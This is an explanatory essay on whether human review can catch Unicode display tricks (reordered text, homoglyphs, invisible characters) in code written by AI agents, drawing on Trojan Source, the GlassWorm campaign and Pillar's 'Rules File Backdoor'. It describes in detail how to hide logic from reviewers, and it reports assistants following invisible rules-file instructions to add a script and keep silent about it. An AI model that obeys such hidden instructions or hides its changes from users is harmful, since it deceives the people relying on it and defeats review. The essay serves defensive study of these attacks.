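# Can human review catch invisible manipulations in code written or edited by AI agents?

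## What the reviewer reads and what the computer runs

Source code is the text in which people, and increasingly AI systems, write computer programs. Many software projects accept a change to that text only after someone other than its author has read it, a practice called code review. The reviewer looks for mistakes and, less often, sabotage, then approves the change or sends it back. Code review relies on the rarely stated assumption that the text on the reviewer's screen is the text the computer will run.

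A display mismatch is a difference between the code a reader sees and the code the computer processes. Invisible characters, characters that look exactly like others, and characters that change the order in which nearby characters appear can all cause one. For their paper *Trojan Source*, Boucher and Anderson built working examples of deliberate mismatches in twelve programming languages. They consider review of every contribution essential, but point out that it fails if the flaw is in the encoding beneath the displayed text.

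Reviewers now also face a lot of code that no person typed. AI agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the changes submitted for review in September 2026 on GitHub, a website where software projects keep and discuss their code. The share in March was 17%. The September total was 110 million, according to GitHub figures that EconoTimes reported in *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Such a draft may have no human author who would know if a strange character had got in.

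### One line, two paths

In Python, a widely used programming language, the line `total = 0` sets a variable named "total" to zero. The line is stored on disk as nine bytes (numbers from 0 to 255), one for each character. One program turns those bytes into the text the reviewer sees, and a different program turns them into what the computer does.

Boucher and Anderson describe how software turns the bytes of a file into the text a reviewer sees. A text editor, or the web page where a reviewer reads code, first decodes the bytes into code points, the numbers that Unicode, the common text standard, assigns to characters. For example, t is 116 and o is 111. The software then looks up the character for each number, applies any control characters that affect the layout, and draws a glyph for each remaining character. A glyph is a shape from whatever font the reader's software uses.

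Unicode assigns each character a number but does not fix its shape on screen. *General Structure*, a chapter of the Unicode standard, describes a font and its rendering software as defining "an arbitrary mapping" from characters to glyphs. One glyph can stand for several characters, and one character can need several glyphs. Two programs need not display the same text identically, since the standard requires only that each make it legible. The order on screen can also differ from the order in the file. A file holds text in what the Unicode Consortium calls logical order, roughly the order in which a person types it, and the rendering software determines where each glyph goes. The two orders match for English, but Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, and a line that mixes them with English needs rules for arranging the text. Those rules occasionally give the wrong result, so Unicode also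 includes invisible characters that let a writer set the direction by hand.

The other path leads to execution. A compiler translates source code into lower-level instructions that a machine can run, while an interpreter runs the program more directly. *Lexical analysis*, a chapter of Python's reference manual, describes the first steps for that language. The interpreter decodes the bytes into characters, using UTF-8 unless the file declares another encoding. It then groups the characters into tokens, the smallest units that mean something in the language. In the example, the tokens that matter are a name, an equals sign and a number. A parser then works out how the tokens fit together, and the program can run. The interpreter discards comments, the notes that programmers leave for one another, before the program runs.

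Fonts and the display order of glyphs play no part in this second path. Boucher and Anderson observe that compilers and interpreters typically do not process layout controls before they parse the code. Python rejects a stray control character among its tokens but allows nearly anything inside comments and quoted text. The two paths therefore share at most their first step, decoding bytes into code points, and only if the viewer and the interpreter use the same encoding.

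### Two words that look the same

Now suppose a programmer retypes the line, using a Russian keyboard layout for the o in "total". The Cyrillic alphabet has its own o, with code point 1086. UTF-8 needs two bytes for it, so the line grows to ten bytes. It still has nine characters, and in most fonts it looks the same.

Python permits Cyrillic letters in names, so it creates a second variable here instead of raising an error. If a later line adds something to the first "total" and another line prints the second, the program prints zero, and a person reading the code will struggle to see why. A direct comparison of the two words in Python returns "False". Python converts every name to a standard form before comparing it with others. This merges certain variants of the same letter, such as the wide Latin letters in some East Asian character sets, but it does not merge letters from different alphabets.

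This happens to people by accident. *Unicode Source Code Handling* (Leroy and Davis, 2024), the Unicode Consortium's guidance for programming tools, describes a Russian-speaking programmer who wants to name something with "HTTP" followed by the Russian word for "response". The programmer starts the Russian word on the Latin keyboard layout, notices, deletes the letters that look wrong and switches to the Cyrillic layout. The Latin capital O stays because it looks the same as the Cyrillic one. When the programmer later types the name with the Cyrillic O, the compiler reports that no such name exists. Leroy and Davis write of this error that "no amount of time spent looking at the code will reveal it".

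The Unicode Consortium acknowledges that the Latin, Cyrillic and Greek o look alike, and it deliberately gives them separate code points. The letters belong to different scripts, and many older encodings already distinguished them, so merging them would have made it impossible to convert old text to Unicode and back without loss. The Consortium can't merge them now either, because under its stability rules an assigned code point keeps its character permanently. Any repair therefore has to come from the programming languages, editors and review tools built on the standard, and Leroy and Davis address their advice to the people who develop them.

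Let *s* be the stored file, *r*(*s*) the picture that a given screen makes of it, and *p*(*s*) the program that the computer gets out of it. The reviewer judges *r*(*s*), and the computer runs *p*(*s*). The reviewer can tell from the picture what the program does only if any two files with the same picture produce the same program, meaning that *p*(*s*) = *p*(*t*) whenever *r*(*s*) = *r*(*t*). The two versions of "total" break this condition because they differ in a single letter but look the same.

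Leroy and Davis call this same failure, in which two lines that differ in memory look the same or confusingly similar, the basic problem. Nobody can guarantee the condition, because font designers and the makers of review pages control parts of *r*, the developers of each language control *p*, and the Unicode Consortium supplies the numbers that both start from. For code in plain English letters, the condition holds well enough that most programmers never need to think about it, which is probably why so much of software practice relies on it.

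### From an agent's edit to an approval

A coding agent is an AI system that reads, writes and edits files and runs commands in a software project. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its own agent, describes a loop of gathering context, acting and checking the result. If a user asks an agent to fix failing tests, it might run the tests, read the error messages, search for the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again. One request can involve dozens of such steps, and the user may watch all of them or none.

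Other agents work out of the user's sight. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes one that works in a temporary environment on GitHub. The agent puts its changes on a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main code unchanged, and writes the accompanying messages. The user can ask for more changes on the branch before anything goes to review.

The agent produces a patch, a proposed set of changes to the code. A person reviews it by reading a diff, which shows the lines the patch adds, removes or changes. Software compares the old and new files as stored text, then displays the result as it would any other text, using fonts to turn code points into visible characters. If a patch swapped the Latin o in an existing "total" for a Cyrillic one, the diff would show one line marked as removed and an apparently identical line marked as added. That is odd enough to make a careful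 reviewer stop. But agents also write a lot of new code, and when the line with the Cyrillic letter is new, the diff has no older version to show beside it, so the reviewer sees nothing unusual.

A patch usually reaches its reviewers as a pull request, a request to merge it into the project. According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, the page for each pull request has one tab for the diff, another for the results of automated checks, and a status box that lists anything still blocking the merge, including missing approvals. An approval here is a person's recorded consent to merge the patch.

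Projects can require a certain number of approvals before a patch is merged. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the person who set the agent to work does not count towards that number, so someone else must approve the patch. By default, GitHub also holds back the project's automated jobs until someone has inspected the patch and clicked a button to run them, because those jobs can have access to passwords and keys. Code from a patch may therefore run with that access before anyone has agreed to merge it. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let an AI reviewer's approval count towards the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), though the setting is off by default.

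The other kind of approval happens earlier, while the agent is still working. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks for approval before it edits a file or runs a command. Each approval covers a single action, and the user often gives it while doing something else. This kind of approval has also become less common now that Claude Code starts in a mode where an automated classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. Users who want to be asked each time have to choose manual mode.

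Refusing an action can stop an agent from doing immediate damage, such as deleting a database, while refusing a merge keeps a flaw out of a product that people may use for years. But a permission prompt, like a diff, is text on a screen, so the user who reads it depends on the same steps of decoding and drawing.

### A fault missed and a fault never shown

Reviewers can miss a fault even when it is in front of them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with its agent and replaced one routine permission prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers could read the command's text, but only 143 of them refused it. The figure may not apply to people guarding their own code, because the testers were not working on their own projects and Anthropic was making a case for its automated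 alternative.

Review can also fail because the fault isn't visible on screen. When GitHub introduced a warning about hidden characters, it described code that can "appear one way and be interpreted another way". A reviewer may carefully read and understand every line as displayed, yet approve code that does something different when it runs.

The chance that a reviewer catches a fault by reading is the chance that the screen shows it multiplied by the chance that the reviewer notices it when it is shown. Nearly everything people do to improve review, such as making patches smaller, allowing more time, improving training or adding reviewers, aims to raise the second probability. If two reviewers each independently notice half of the faults on the screen, together they will notice three quarters. But if the screen doesn't show a fault, adding reviewers won't help them catch it by reading, because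 they all see the same display.

The two failures are not always distinct, because some fonts draw lookalike letters slightly differently and a careful reader might notice. Reviewers can also search the file or run the program. A search for "total" will find one variable and not the other, because it compares code points. Running the program may reveal that it misbehaves, because the result depends on what the computer executes, not on how the code looks. Boucher and Anderson acknowledge that their attack succeeds only if the altered logic is subtle enough to survive later testing. But an approval does not usually record whether the reviewer searched or tested the code, so it may mean only that someone read the diff and was satisfied with it.

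If the screen can omit the manipulation a reviewer is looking for, what does approval establish about the code that runs? The question matters to anyone who approves an agent's work or relies on someone else's approval.

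## Recognising the ways code can look different from what it does

The Cyrillic o in "total" is a small example of a problem that Boucher and Anderson disclosed in 2021 and presented at USENIX Security in 2023. Their *Trojan Source* paper covers three ways code can look different from what is in the file. Reordered text appears on the screen in a different order from the one in the file. A homoglyph looks the same as another character but has a different code point. An invisible character is in the file but does not show on the screen.

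| Class | What the reviewer believes | What the computer does | What a machine can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered text | The line means what it says when read across the screen | Follows the order in the file, where a comment may turn out to be code, or code a comment | Bidirectional control characters, or right-to-left letters next to code |
| Homoglyphs | Two names are the same, or a symbol is the usual one | Treats them as different | A letter from an unexpected alphabet, or two different names that look alike |
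| Invisible characters | Nothing is there | Processes an extra character, which can change a name, a string or the end of a comment | The character's code point |

Other writers classify these manipulations differently. Davis (2023), in *Source Code Handling*, lists misleading line breaks as a separate class, alongside reordering and lookalikes. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), a study of how well GPT models understand source code, adds characters such as the backspace, which can remove a neighbouring character from the display. Both are grouped under invisible characters here because each effect comes from a character that is not itself displayed.

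### Reordered text

Hebrew text runs from right to left, but the numbers in it run from left to right. Software lays out such text using the Unicode Bidirectional Algorithm (Unicode Consortium, 2025), which places each character according to its own direction and that of its neighbours. But a part number made of English letters, digits and Hebrew letters may need to run from right to left throughout, which the software cannot detect. The writer can then set the direction by hand with a bidirectional control character, one of twelve invisible characters that Unicode provides for this purpose.

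Under the Consortium's rules, these characters affect only how text is displayed, and software should ignore them when comparing or parsing it. That makes sense for a letter or a web page, but in source code it means the reader can see the code in a different order from the one the compiler processes.

Like Python, most languages reject a control character in the middle of code but accept one in a comment or a string (text in quotation marks that the program handles as data). They allow this because programmers want to write comments in Hebrew and programs need to hold messages in Arabic. But the layout rules apply regardless of where a comment or string begins and ends, so a control character inside a comment can move the code around it on the screen, as Boucher and Anderson realised. They also made sure that the rearranged line still looked like valid code, because a jumble would attract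 attention. A line break ends the effect of any control character, so each distortion stays within a single line.

"Trojan Source: Invisible Vulnerabilities" describes three effects. One of them, the early return, makes a function (a named piece of a program) stop before it has done its job. In the paper's Python example, the function is meant to take money out of a bank account. On the screen, it opens with a comment about its purpose, and the word "return" appears to be part of that comment. In the file, "return" is outside the comment, so the computer executes it and leaves the function before any money is withdrawn. A reader would expect Alice's balance to be 50 afterwards, but it is still 100.

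Another effect makes a commented-out check look like working code. In the C example, the code appears to contain a test that only administrators should pass. The whole test is inside a comment, so the compiler skips it and, for every user, the program prints "You are an admin."

A stretched string looks equal to another string but fails a comparison with it. In one JavaScript example, the code appears to check whether someone's access level is anything other than "user", with a comment after the check. The apparent comment is actually part of the string, so the program compares "user" with a longer string, finds that they differ, and reports that the person is an administrator.

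The same trick could affect the permission prompts of coding agents. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), a paper on the security of the software around such agents, warns that when a person approves a command with administrator rights, the command that runs may differ from the one displayed.

Reordering can also make a symbol appear reversed. Display software mirrors brackets and the less-than and greater-than signs in right-to-left text, so that an opening bracket still faces the words it encloses. Leroy and Davis give a line of Rust code that appears to shift a number's binary digits eight places to the right, which would divide it by 256, but actually shifts them to the left, which multiplies it by 256.

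Code can be displayed in a misleading order even without control characters. Leroy and Davis also show a loop in Ada that appears to run through the Hebrew alphabet from the first letter to the last. In the file, the last letter comes first, so the range is empty and the loop never runs. The line contains only ordinary code and two Hebrew letters, which the standard layout rules display from right to left. A search for the twelve control characters would find every reordering example in the *Trojan Source* paper but miss this one.

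### Twelve languages, with uneven results

In the first version of their paper, Boucher and Anderson confirmed the reordering attack in C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Java, Rust, Go and Python. The 2023 version adds SQL (database queries), Bash (system commands), Assembly (machine instructions) and Solidity (blockchain contracts). Each test program looked as though it would print nothing, yet it printed the line about being an administrator.

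The pair repeated the experiments with a Chinese and an Israeli text standard and got the same results. They expect any standard that can mix writing directions to have the same weakness.

All three effects worked in all twelve languages. In ten of the 36 combinations, though, the displayed code departed from the language's usual style, which a reviewer could notice.

| Languages | Early return | Check that is really a comment | Stretched string |
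|---|---|---|---|
| Python, SQL | Looks normal | Looks normal | Looks normal |
| C, C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, Rust, Go, Bash | Looks unusual | Looks normal | Looks normal |
| Assembly, Solidity | Looks normal | Looks normal | Looks unusual |

The early return looks unusual in C because comments open with `/*` and close with `*/`, so when the text runs backwards, the closing mark looks like an opening one. A mark that reads the same in both directions avoids this, but few programmers write comments that way, and the semicolon at the end of the line can still look out of place.

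The compilers were less help. Rust's compiler warned about an unused variable in the example with the disabled check, but Boucher and Anderson say an attacker could easily avoid the warning. Solidity's compiler already rejected some bidirectional control characters, but it allowed a newer group called isolates, which was enough for the attack to work. The two researchers were surprised that C# allowed control characters in variable names and ignored them, so that two names differing only by a control character referred to the same variable.

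The researchers wrote these short programs for the purpose. They prove that compilers at the time accepted such code, but the paper includes no trial with reviewers, so it doesn't show how often people miss it.

The Trojan Source website, *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*, nevertheless states that these encodings "produce no visual artifacts". The paper's own results show that this is overstated. *On “Trojan Source” Attacks* (2021), a critical reply, points out that people had been publishing similar tricks since 2017 and that any editor that colours comments differently from code exposes the paper's examples. The disabled check, for instance, should appear in the colour of a comment.

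Boucher and Anderson found that the colours depended on both the editor and the attack. They also doubted that most developers would notice an odd colour, let alone investigate it. The software security researcher David Wheeler describes an experience that supports their doubt in *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* (2020). While collecting deceptive programs for a study, he opened a Python sample and did not notice the colouring that gave it away. If someone studying deceptive code can overlook the colours, a reviewer reading an ordinary patch probably will too.

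The cursor can also reveal reordered text. It follows the stored order, so it typically jumps when a reader moves through the line with the arrow keys. But few people step through a patch one character at a time, and a reviewer who only scrolls won't see the jump.

### Homoglyphs

For their homoglyph test, Boucher and Anderson defined two functions whose names both looked like "sayHello". One name had a Latin H and the other a Cyrillic letter that looks like it. A program that seemed to call the greeting function printed "Goodbye, World!" instead. The test succeeded in ten of the twelve languages, all except Assembly and Solidity.

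Results also varied between compilers for the same language. GNU's C and C++ compilers stopped with an error, while Apple's accepted the code. The GNU result may be due to an old version. Boucher and Anderson list version 7.6, but GNU's compilers did not accept letters such as π directly in names until version 10, according to a release note by Hyatt (2020), *gcc-wwwdocs branch master updated*. A current GNU compiler would probably accept the Cyrillic letter too.

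Rust's compiler produced the program but issued a warning. According to a Unicode Consortium proposal on source code spoofing, the compiler warns if two names in the same library are confusable. It also warns if a library uses an additional alphabet only for letters that resemble those of an alphabet already in use, as with a lone Cyrillic H. A library with genuine Russian names would not trigger the alphabet warning, because those names contain letters with no Latin lookalike. The compiler would then have to catch the problem by comparing names.

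The same substitution could do harm in a function that handles passwords. Boucher and Anderson imagine a lookalike of a function called "hashPassword", which scrambles a password before the program stores it. The lookalike sends the original password to an attacker, then calls the real function and returns its result. The program would still work normally, so a test that checks only the returned value would pass.

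Replacing a single letter with a lookalike can also change an algorithm. Leroy and Davis describe a short C program that appears to set every cell of a table to zero but clears only the diagonal. This happens because the inner loop's counter is a Cyrillic letter, while the line that clears a cell uses the Latin letter that looks the same.

Symbols have lookalikes too. *The Invisible JavaScript Backdoor*, published by the security consultancy Certitude, gives an example in which a letter for a click consonant replaces an exclamation mark. The line appears to check whether the program is running anywhere other than in production, the live version that customers use. JavaScript instead treats the click letter as the last letter of a new variable's name and stores a value in that variable. Because JavaScript counts that value as true, the program skips its permission check even in production.

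*What You See Is Not Always What You Get* distinguishes the Unicode Consortium's list of characters that fonts are meant to draw identically from its list of characters that people commonly confuse. Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, studied 40 language varieties as part of research on hiding marks in text. They found lookalikes from other alphabets in every script, but these offered far fewer substitutions outside Latin, Cyrillic and Greek, which share many letter shapes. Their measures of visual similarity depend on the fonts, and they did not test human readers.

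Nemecek and colleagues also ran their lookalikes through the kind of conversion that Python applies to names. It merged 96% of the pairs in which one character is a formal variant of the other, but left 93% of the pairs from different alphabets unmerged.

Syntax highlighting won't expose a homoglyph in a name, because the editor colours the lookalike name the same way as the original. A reviewer may still wonder why a patch defines a function that seems to exist already. But the second definition can be in a library that the project imports, so the patch needs only a call that looks routine.

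A program can immediately tell lookalike letters apart, but it also needs a way to decide which ones are suspicious. A Cyrillic letter is normal in a Russian name, so the useful signs are a name that mixes alphabets or two names that differ only in lookalike letters.

### Invisible characters

Boucher and Anderson expected invisible characters to work in function names as well. An attacker would define a second version of a standard function, with an invisible character in its name, and call it from code that looked ordinary. But nearly all the compilers they tried reported an error. The exceptions were SQL, shell scripts and Apple's C compiler, which only gave a warning. The researchers concluded that the attack was unlikely to work in practice.

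Certitude had meanwhile found an invisible character that does work in JavaScript variable names. It is a filler from the Korean script, which JavaScript allows there because Unicode classes it as a letter. Certitude built a small web service that appears to run two fixed commands to check a network connection. The service also runs a further command from anyone who knows the invisible variable name.

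The existing compiler defence that Boucher and Anderson's paper describes is against names containing zero-width spaces, which no language counts as letters. Their negative result is therefore good evidence about that kind of character, but not about invisible characters in general.

Attackers can also use invisible characters outside names. One inside a string makes it unequal to a string that looks identical, without any reordering. After the disclosure, open-source contributors suggested another attack, which uses an invisible character to split the mark that closes a comment. The comment looks closed to a reader, but the compiler doesn't recognise the split mark and skips the lines that follow. In the paper's Rust example, the entire body of a function becomes part of the comment, so the program prints nothing.

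Line breaks can mislead in the same way, because Unicode has several characters for them and not every language recognises all of them. Leroy and Davis describe a C program with a comment on one line and a safety check on the next. The character between them is a line break to the editor but not to the compiler, so the compiler treats the check as part of the comment. In their Ada example, the compiler recognises a line break that the editor doesn't display, so what looks like the rest of a comment is a live instruction.

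Colouring is unlikely to expose either program. The editor uses its own rule for line breaks to decide where a comment ends, so its colouring matches the mistaken display. The Korean filler leaves nothing on the screen to colour. Certitude observed that the character was slightly wider than an ordinary letter in the popular editor Visual Studio Code, but this shows up only as a somewhat large gap after a comma.

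Whether a character is invisible can depend on the program that displays it. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes a test of the 235 Unicode control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a data file. Of these, 130 drew nothing and left the layout unchanged, but according to the paper, some of them may still show up in certain browsers or editors.

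An invisible character with no width is the hardest to see, because it leaves neither a shape nor a gap. Homoglyphs are impossible to tell apart by eye only where the font draws both characters alike, and reordered text usually leaves some clue, such as an odd comment mark or a colour in the wrong place. A program can find an invisible character as easily as any other, provided it checks for the right ones. The Korean filler isn't among the 235 characters in that test, because Unicode classes it as a letter.

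### Misleading code with nothing hidden

Programmers could deceive reviewers long before anyone used Unicode to do it. Wheeler calls source code "underhanded" if it looks harmless to a human reader but does something malicious, and he traces contests in writing such code back to 2004. In 2003, experienced developers spotted an attempt to insert a backdoor into Linux. The code had one equals sign, which stores a value in C, where a reader would expect two, which compare values.

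Other examples rely on a reader's habits. The Python sample that Wheeler overlooked contains two slashes, which begin a comment in many languages but not in Python. A winning entry in the Underhanded C Contest used the same name for two sizes of number in different files, so part of the program misread the data, with a zero appearing in every other position. All of this is visible on the screen, and a reviewer who knows the language well enough could work out what the code does.

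The difference becomes clear if a reviewer retypes the code into an empty file exactly as it appears on screen, using a plain English keyboard. The Linux code would be just as dangerous, because it would still contain the single equals sign. The "sayHello" program would behave differently or fail to compile, because both functions would now have a Latin H and therefore the same name.

The boundary is not perfectly sharp. In a message quoted by Bressers in *Re: Trojan Source Attacks* (2021), Wheeler regards Trojan Source as a special case of underhanded code and counts the digit 1 and the small letter l among the common lookalikes. Both are on every English keyboard. In 2000, fraudsters registered a lookalike of paypal.com with a capital I in place of the final l. Characters like these are homoglyphs if they look alike in the font being used, and merely easy to misread if they don't.

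*On “Trojan Source” Attacks* argues that the fuss over Unicode distracts from the larger danger, because anyone who can submit arbitrary changes can probably find subtler ways to hide a malicious one and more easily pass it off as a mistake. This is a fair point, since a bidirectional control character in a project written only in English would be harder to explain away than the missing equals sign in the Linux change. But the two problems need different remedies. Software can find the control character without understanding the program, while a search for unusual characters would not have caught the Linux change.

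## Tracing how a hidden change gets into an AI-written patch

A character that deceives reviewers can get into a project in several ways. An outsider can plant it among harmless-looking changes, which an AI system may have written. An outsider can also hide instructions in a file that a coding agent reads, so that an honest agent writes harmful code. An agent can copy the character from a tainted source by accident, or attack the project on its own initiative.

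The public evidence for these routes is uneven. Criminals have used invisible characters against well over a hundred real projects, and researchers have misled two popular coding assistants with hidden instructions. An agent has sent malicious code to a real project without anyone telling it to. But there appears to be no public case of an agent choosing to use hidden characters or copying harmful ones into a patch.

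### GlassWorm from 2025 to the present

GlassWorm is a criminal campaign that infects programmers' computers to steal passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency. It spreads itself by using stolen credentials to publish more infected software, according to SC Media's *GlassWorm attackers activate new ‘sleeper’ extensions on Open VSX*.

Makari (2026), in *Glassworm Is Back*, traces the technique to March 2025, when the security company Aikido found invisible characters in packages on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code that programmers build into their own software. In October the same technique appeared on Open VSX, a registry of extensions for code editors. SecurityWeek's *Dozens of Open VSX Extension Clones Linked to GlassWorm Malware* puts that first batch at a dozen extensions, probably with thousands of downloads. By the end of the month the attackers had moved on to GitHub repositories,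 which store projects' files and change histories.

The attackers then stopped using invisible characters for a while. In late November, Koi, a security company that had investigated the first wave, found new extensions containing compiled programs instead. Hardly anyone tries to read the machine instructions in a compiled program, so the attackers could hide their code without invisible characters.

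The characters appeared again in March 2026. Makari searched GitHub for the code that unpacked the hidden text and found at least 151 affected repositories, which the attackers seem to have altered between 3 and 9 March. The real number was higher, because many repositories had disappeared before the search. One affected repository was a benchmark from the organisation behind the coding agent OpenCode. Koi's *GlassWorm Strikes Again* (2026) also reports invisible code in MCP servers, programs that connect AI agents to outside tools and data.

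Other counts from that month are higher, mostly because they include other things. Sharma's *ForceMemo* (2026) describes an attack on more than 240 Python repositories that began on 8 March. The malware used ordinary encoding, which appears on screen as a long block of meaningless text. Both *ForceMemo* and OpenSourceMalware's *GlassWorm Invades GitHub, NPM, VS Code, and Python* link this attack to GlassWorm because both sets of malware fetched their instructions from the same address on a public blockchain. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* gives another figure, for repositories that the attackers altered using stolen credentials.

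| Count | What it covers | Invisible characters |
|---|---|---|
| At least 151 (Makari) | GitHub repositories, 3 to 9 March 2026 | Yes |
| More than 240 (Sharma) | Python repositories on GitHub, 8 to 13 March | No |
| At least 433 (OpenSourceMalware) | GitHub repositories, npm packages and editor extensions together | In some |
| More than 300 (CrowdStrike) | GitHub repositories altered with stolen credentials | Not specified |

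OpenSourceMalware's subtitle refers to more than 430 GitHub projects, but its breakdown lists only about 350 on GitHub. The rest are 72 extensions and about ten npm packages. It also counts 200 Python repositories, while Sharma counts 240. Makari's 151 is the figure to use for invisible code on GitHub, as a minimum.

SC Media reports that in April the attackers put 73 "sleeper" extensions on Open VSX and activated six of them to deliver malware. On 26 May CrowdStrike, working with Google and the Shadowserver Foundation, cut off all four channels the attackers used to control infected computers. CyberScoop quotes a CrowdStrike executive as saying this would force the attackers to rebuild.

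Security Point Break's *GlassWorm is Back as GlassWASM, Hiding in Open VSX Extensions* (2026) describes a suspected return barely two weeks later, with the malware in WebAssembly, another compiled format. The latest report, Boychenko's *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders* (October 2026), describes two malicious colour themes for Visual Studio Code, part of a GlassWorm-linked group with thousands of installs. The link to GlassWorm doesn't by itself mean that the attackers are using invisible characters again, since they have changed how they hide the malware several times.

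### Did AI write the cover changes?

The hidden code in the March repositories came with changes that looked routine. Makari lists documentation edits, new version numbers, small clean-ups and bug fixes, all in the style of each project. Makari suggests that the attackers may have used AI to write these changes, or may have reworked the projects' own earlier ones, but then argues that there were too many, more than 151, for anyone to have tailored by hand. Tom's Hardware's *Invisible malicious code attacks 151 GitHub repos and VS Code* put the AI explanation directly below its headline.

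The scale makes manual work unlikely, but it isn't evidence for AI over the reuse of old changes. A simple program can rework hundreds of old changes, and these already fit the project's style because its own developers wrote them.

Sharma found the same attackers reusing changes in the Python repositories. They took the latest genuine commit (a recorded change), added malware to it, and kept the original message and author's name. This makes reuse a serious possibility in the other repositories too, although Sharma treats the two attacks as using different delivery methods. Comparing each cover change with the project's earlier history would probably settle the question, since the original of a reused change would appear there. Without that comparison, AI authorship is a plausible guess.

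The malware also contains comments in Russian, which CrowdStrike says could have come from an AI tool rather than a Russian speaker. But these comments are in the malware itself, so they aren't evidence of who or what wrote the cover changes.

Whether a language model wrote a routine-looking change or a program copied it from the project's history may matter less to a reviewer than it seems, because either method now takes an attacker almost no effort. A tidy bug fix in the project's usual style is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the patch is free of hidden manipulation.

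### The visible part of an invisible attack

In the *Trojan Source* examples, the deceptive line is part of the program, but GlassWorm's invisible characters can't run as JavaScript instructions. They are variation selectors, which normally choose between different forms of the character before them. The attackers used them to store text, so the program also needed ordinary, visible code to turn them back into text and run the result.

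OpenSourceMalware shows how this looked in a GitHub diff. The patch added one line with a small conversion routine and another to run the routine's output as a program. The routine's input appeared to be an empty string but held about eight kilobytes of malware.

This is a display mismatch by the retyping test, because anyone who retyped the two lines as they appeared on the screen would get a program that decodes an empty string and does nothing. But even the visible lines made little sense, since a legitimate program has no obvious reason to decode an empty string and run the result.

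A careful reviewer could have refused the change without knowing anything about Unicode, because programmers have long seen it as a warning sign when a program runs text as code. Even a reviewer who didn't understand the conversion routine could have asked why the project needed it. Makari warns developers that they can't rely on visual review to catch what they can't see, but Makari's own count came from searching for the visible code.

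This is less convincing as a criticism of the maintainers, the people who look after these projects. In Scientific American's *Open-source software has an invisible vulnerability. Hackers have found it*, Justin Cappos, who studies software supply chains at New York University, calls blaming them "a bit shortsighted" and says he thinks the security tools are inadequate. That is a fair point about volunteers who review patches in their spare time, though the suspicious line was still visible.

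Many maintainers also had nothing to review. CrowdStrike found that the attackers had used stolen credentials to force-push malicious code into more than 300 repositories. A force-push overwrites the existing history of a branch without a pull request, so unless the project has rules against it, nobody has to approve the change. The magazine instead describes the attackers as submitting what look like small fixes, which a maintainer could refuse.

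Sharma traces one case in detail. A Python project called django-restful-admin had merged a pull request in the usual way. On 10 March 2026 the attackers replaced that merge with a copy that included their malware. The copy kept the original message, author and date of November 2024. A second date, which records when someone last rewrote the commit, was the main clue. In another repository, the two dates were almost nine years apart.

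The malware in django-restful-admin contained no invisible characters. The attackers didn't need them to get past a reviewer, because they changed the code after the pull request had gone through. GlassWorm is therefore poor evidence of how often reviewers miss hidden code, since in many cases no one asked them to review the changes.

### Hidden instructions for an honest agent

Many coding agents read a rules file before they start work, which gives them standing instructions such as which style to follow or which libraries to use. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes how the security company Pillar used invisible characters to hide extra instructions in such a file. Pillar disclosed the attack on 18 March 2025 and called it the "Rules File Backdoor".

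A person who opened the file would see only harmless guidance. The AI assistant also received the hidden text, because a language model processes a file's stored text rather than its appearance on screen. The attack didn't need visible code to unpack the hidden text, since the model could interpret it directly. This is presumably why GitHub later warned that hidden text can mislead "especially" AI.

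Pillar's researchers asked GitHub Copilot and Cursor, two widely used coding assistants, to create a web page. SC Media reports that the hidden instructions were to include an external script, on the pretext that security and company policy required it, and not to mention the script. Both assistants added it without telling the user.

Karliner says the attack is virtually invisible to developers and bypasses typical code reviews. That is true of the instructions, but the script was ordinary code in the finished page. To see it and ask where it came from, a reviewer would have had to read the whole diff, not just the assistant's account of its work.

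Hidden instructions could also lead to changes that are harder to notice than an extra script. Pillar's researchers suggest that an attacker could use them to make the assistant introduce security flaws or leak database passwords. The reviewer would then face underhanded code of the kind Wheeler collected. A scan of the patch for unusual characters would find none, because they are all in the rules file.

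The rules file may have been added to the project months earlier, in a separate patch. Whoever approved it would have seen a few sensible lines about coding style. A rules file therefore deserves at least as careful a review as code, because it can influence every later patch that an agent writes.

Pillar told Cursor about the problem in February 2025 and GitHub in March. Cursor replied that this was not a vulnerability in its platform and that users were responsible for managing the risk. Users can't manage a risk that their screens conceal, though Cursor is right that any agent that follows instructions will follow some bad ones. GitHub, citing Pillar's findings, began to show its warning on 1 May, so anyone who opens such a file on its website at least learns that there is something to look for.

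Pillar's test shows that the route worked on two products in early 2025. It doesn't show how often agents obey hidden instructions, and newer models may be better or worse at resisting them. The test was also a demonstration by researchers, so it is weaker evidence of a real threat than the projects GlassWorm infected.

### Copied text and stray characters

An agent can pass on a hidden character without following any hidden instruction. If it copies a file with an ordinary system command, the copy contains every character in the original, visible or not. If the language model writes the text out again, it may keep the character or replace it with the more common one it resembles.

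The danger depends on what the agent copies. GlassWorm's invisible text is harmless without the visible code that decodes and runs it, so an agent would have to copy both. A homoglyph in a function name or an invisible Korean filler character used as a variable needs no decoder. If an agent copied either from an online example, its patch could deceive a reviewer as effectively as the original.

No public report of this appears to exist. An agent is probably more likely to install tainted code than to copy it, because modern programs rely heavily on packages. Makari lists five infected versions of one npm package for an MCP server, all dated 12 March 2026. Scientific American reports that by 16 March the attackers had also infected two previously clean packages, which together had about 135,000 downloads a month.

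If an agent added such a package to a project, the diff might show only the package's name and version number, both accurate and free of strange characters. The hidden code would be in files that the reviewer had no reason to open. Cappos describes attackers deliberately making a program depend on an extra component and putting the malware there.

Language models can also produce unusual characters that nobody planted in the project. The 2025 paper on data provenance that tested 235 control and format characters deliberately puts invisible characters into training documents, then checks whether a model reproduces them. This method relies on a model's ability to pick up such characters from its training text.

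In a more accidental case, users of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models noticed in spring 2025 that some longer answers contained narrow no-break spaces, which look much like ordinary spaces. These characters turned up in prose, and there is much less public evidence about whether they also appear in code.

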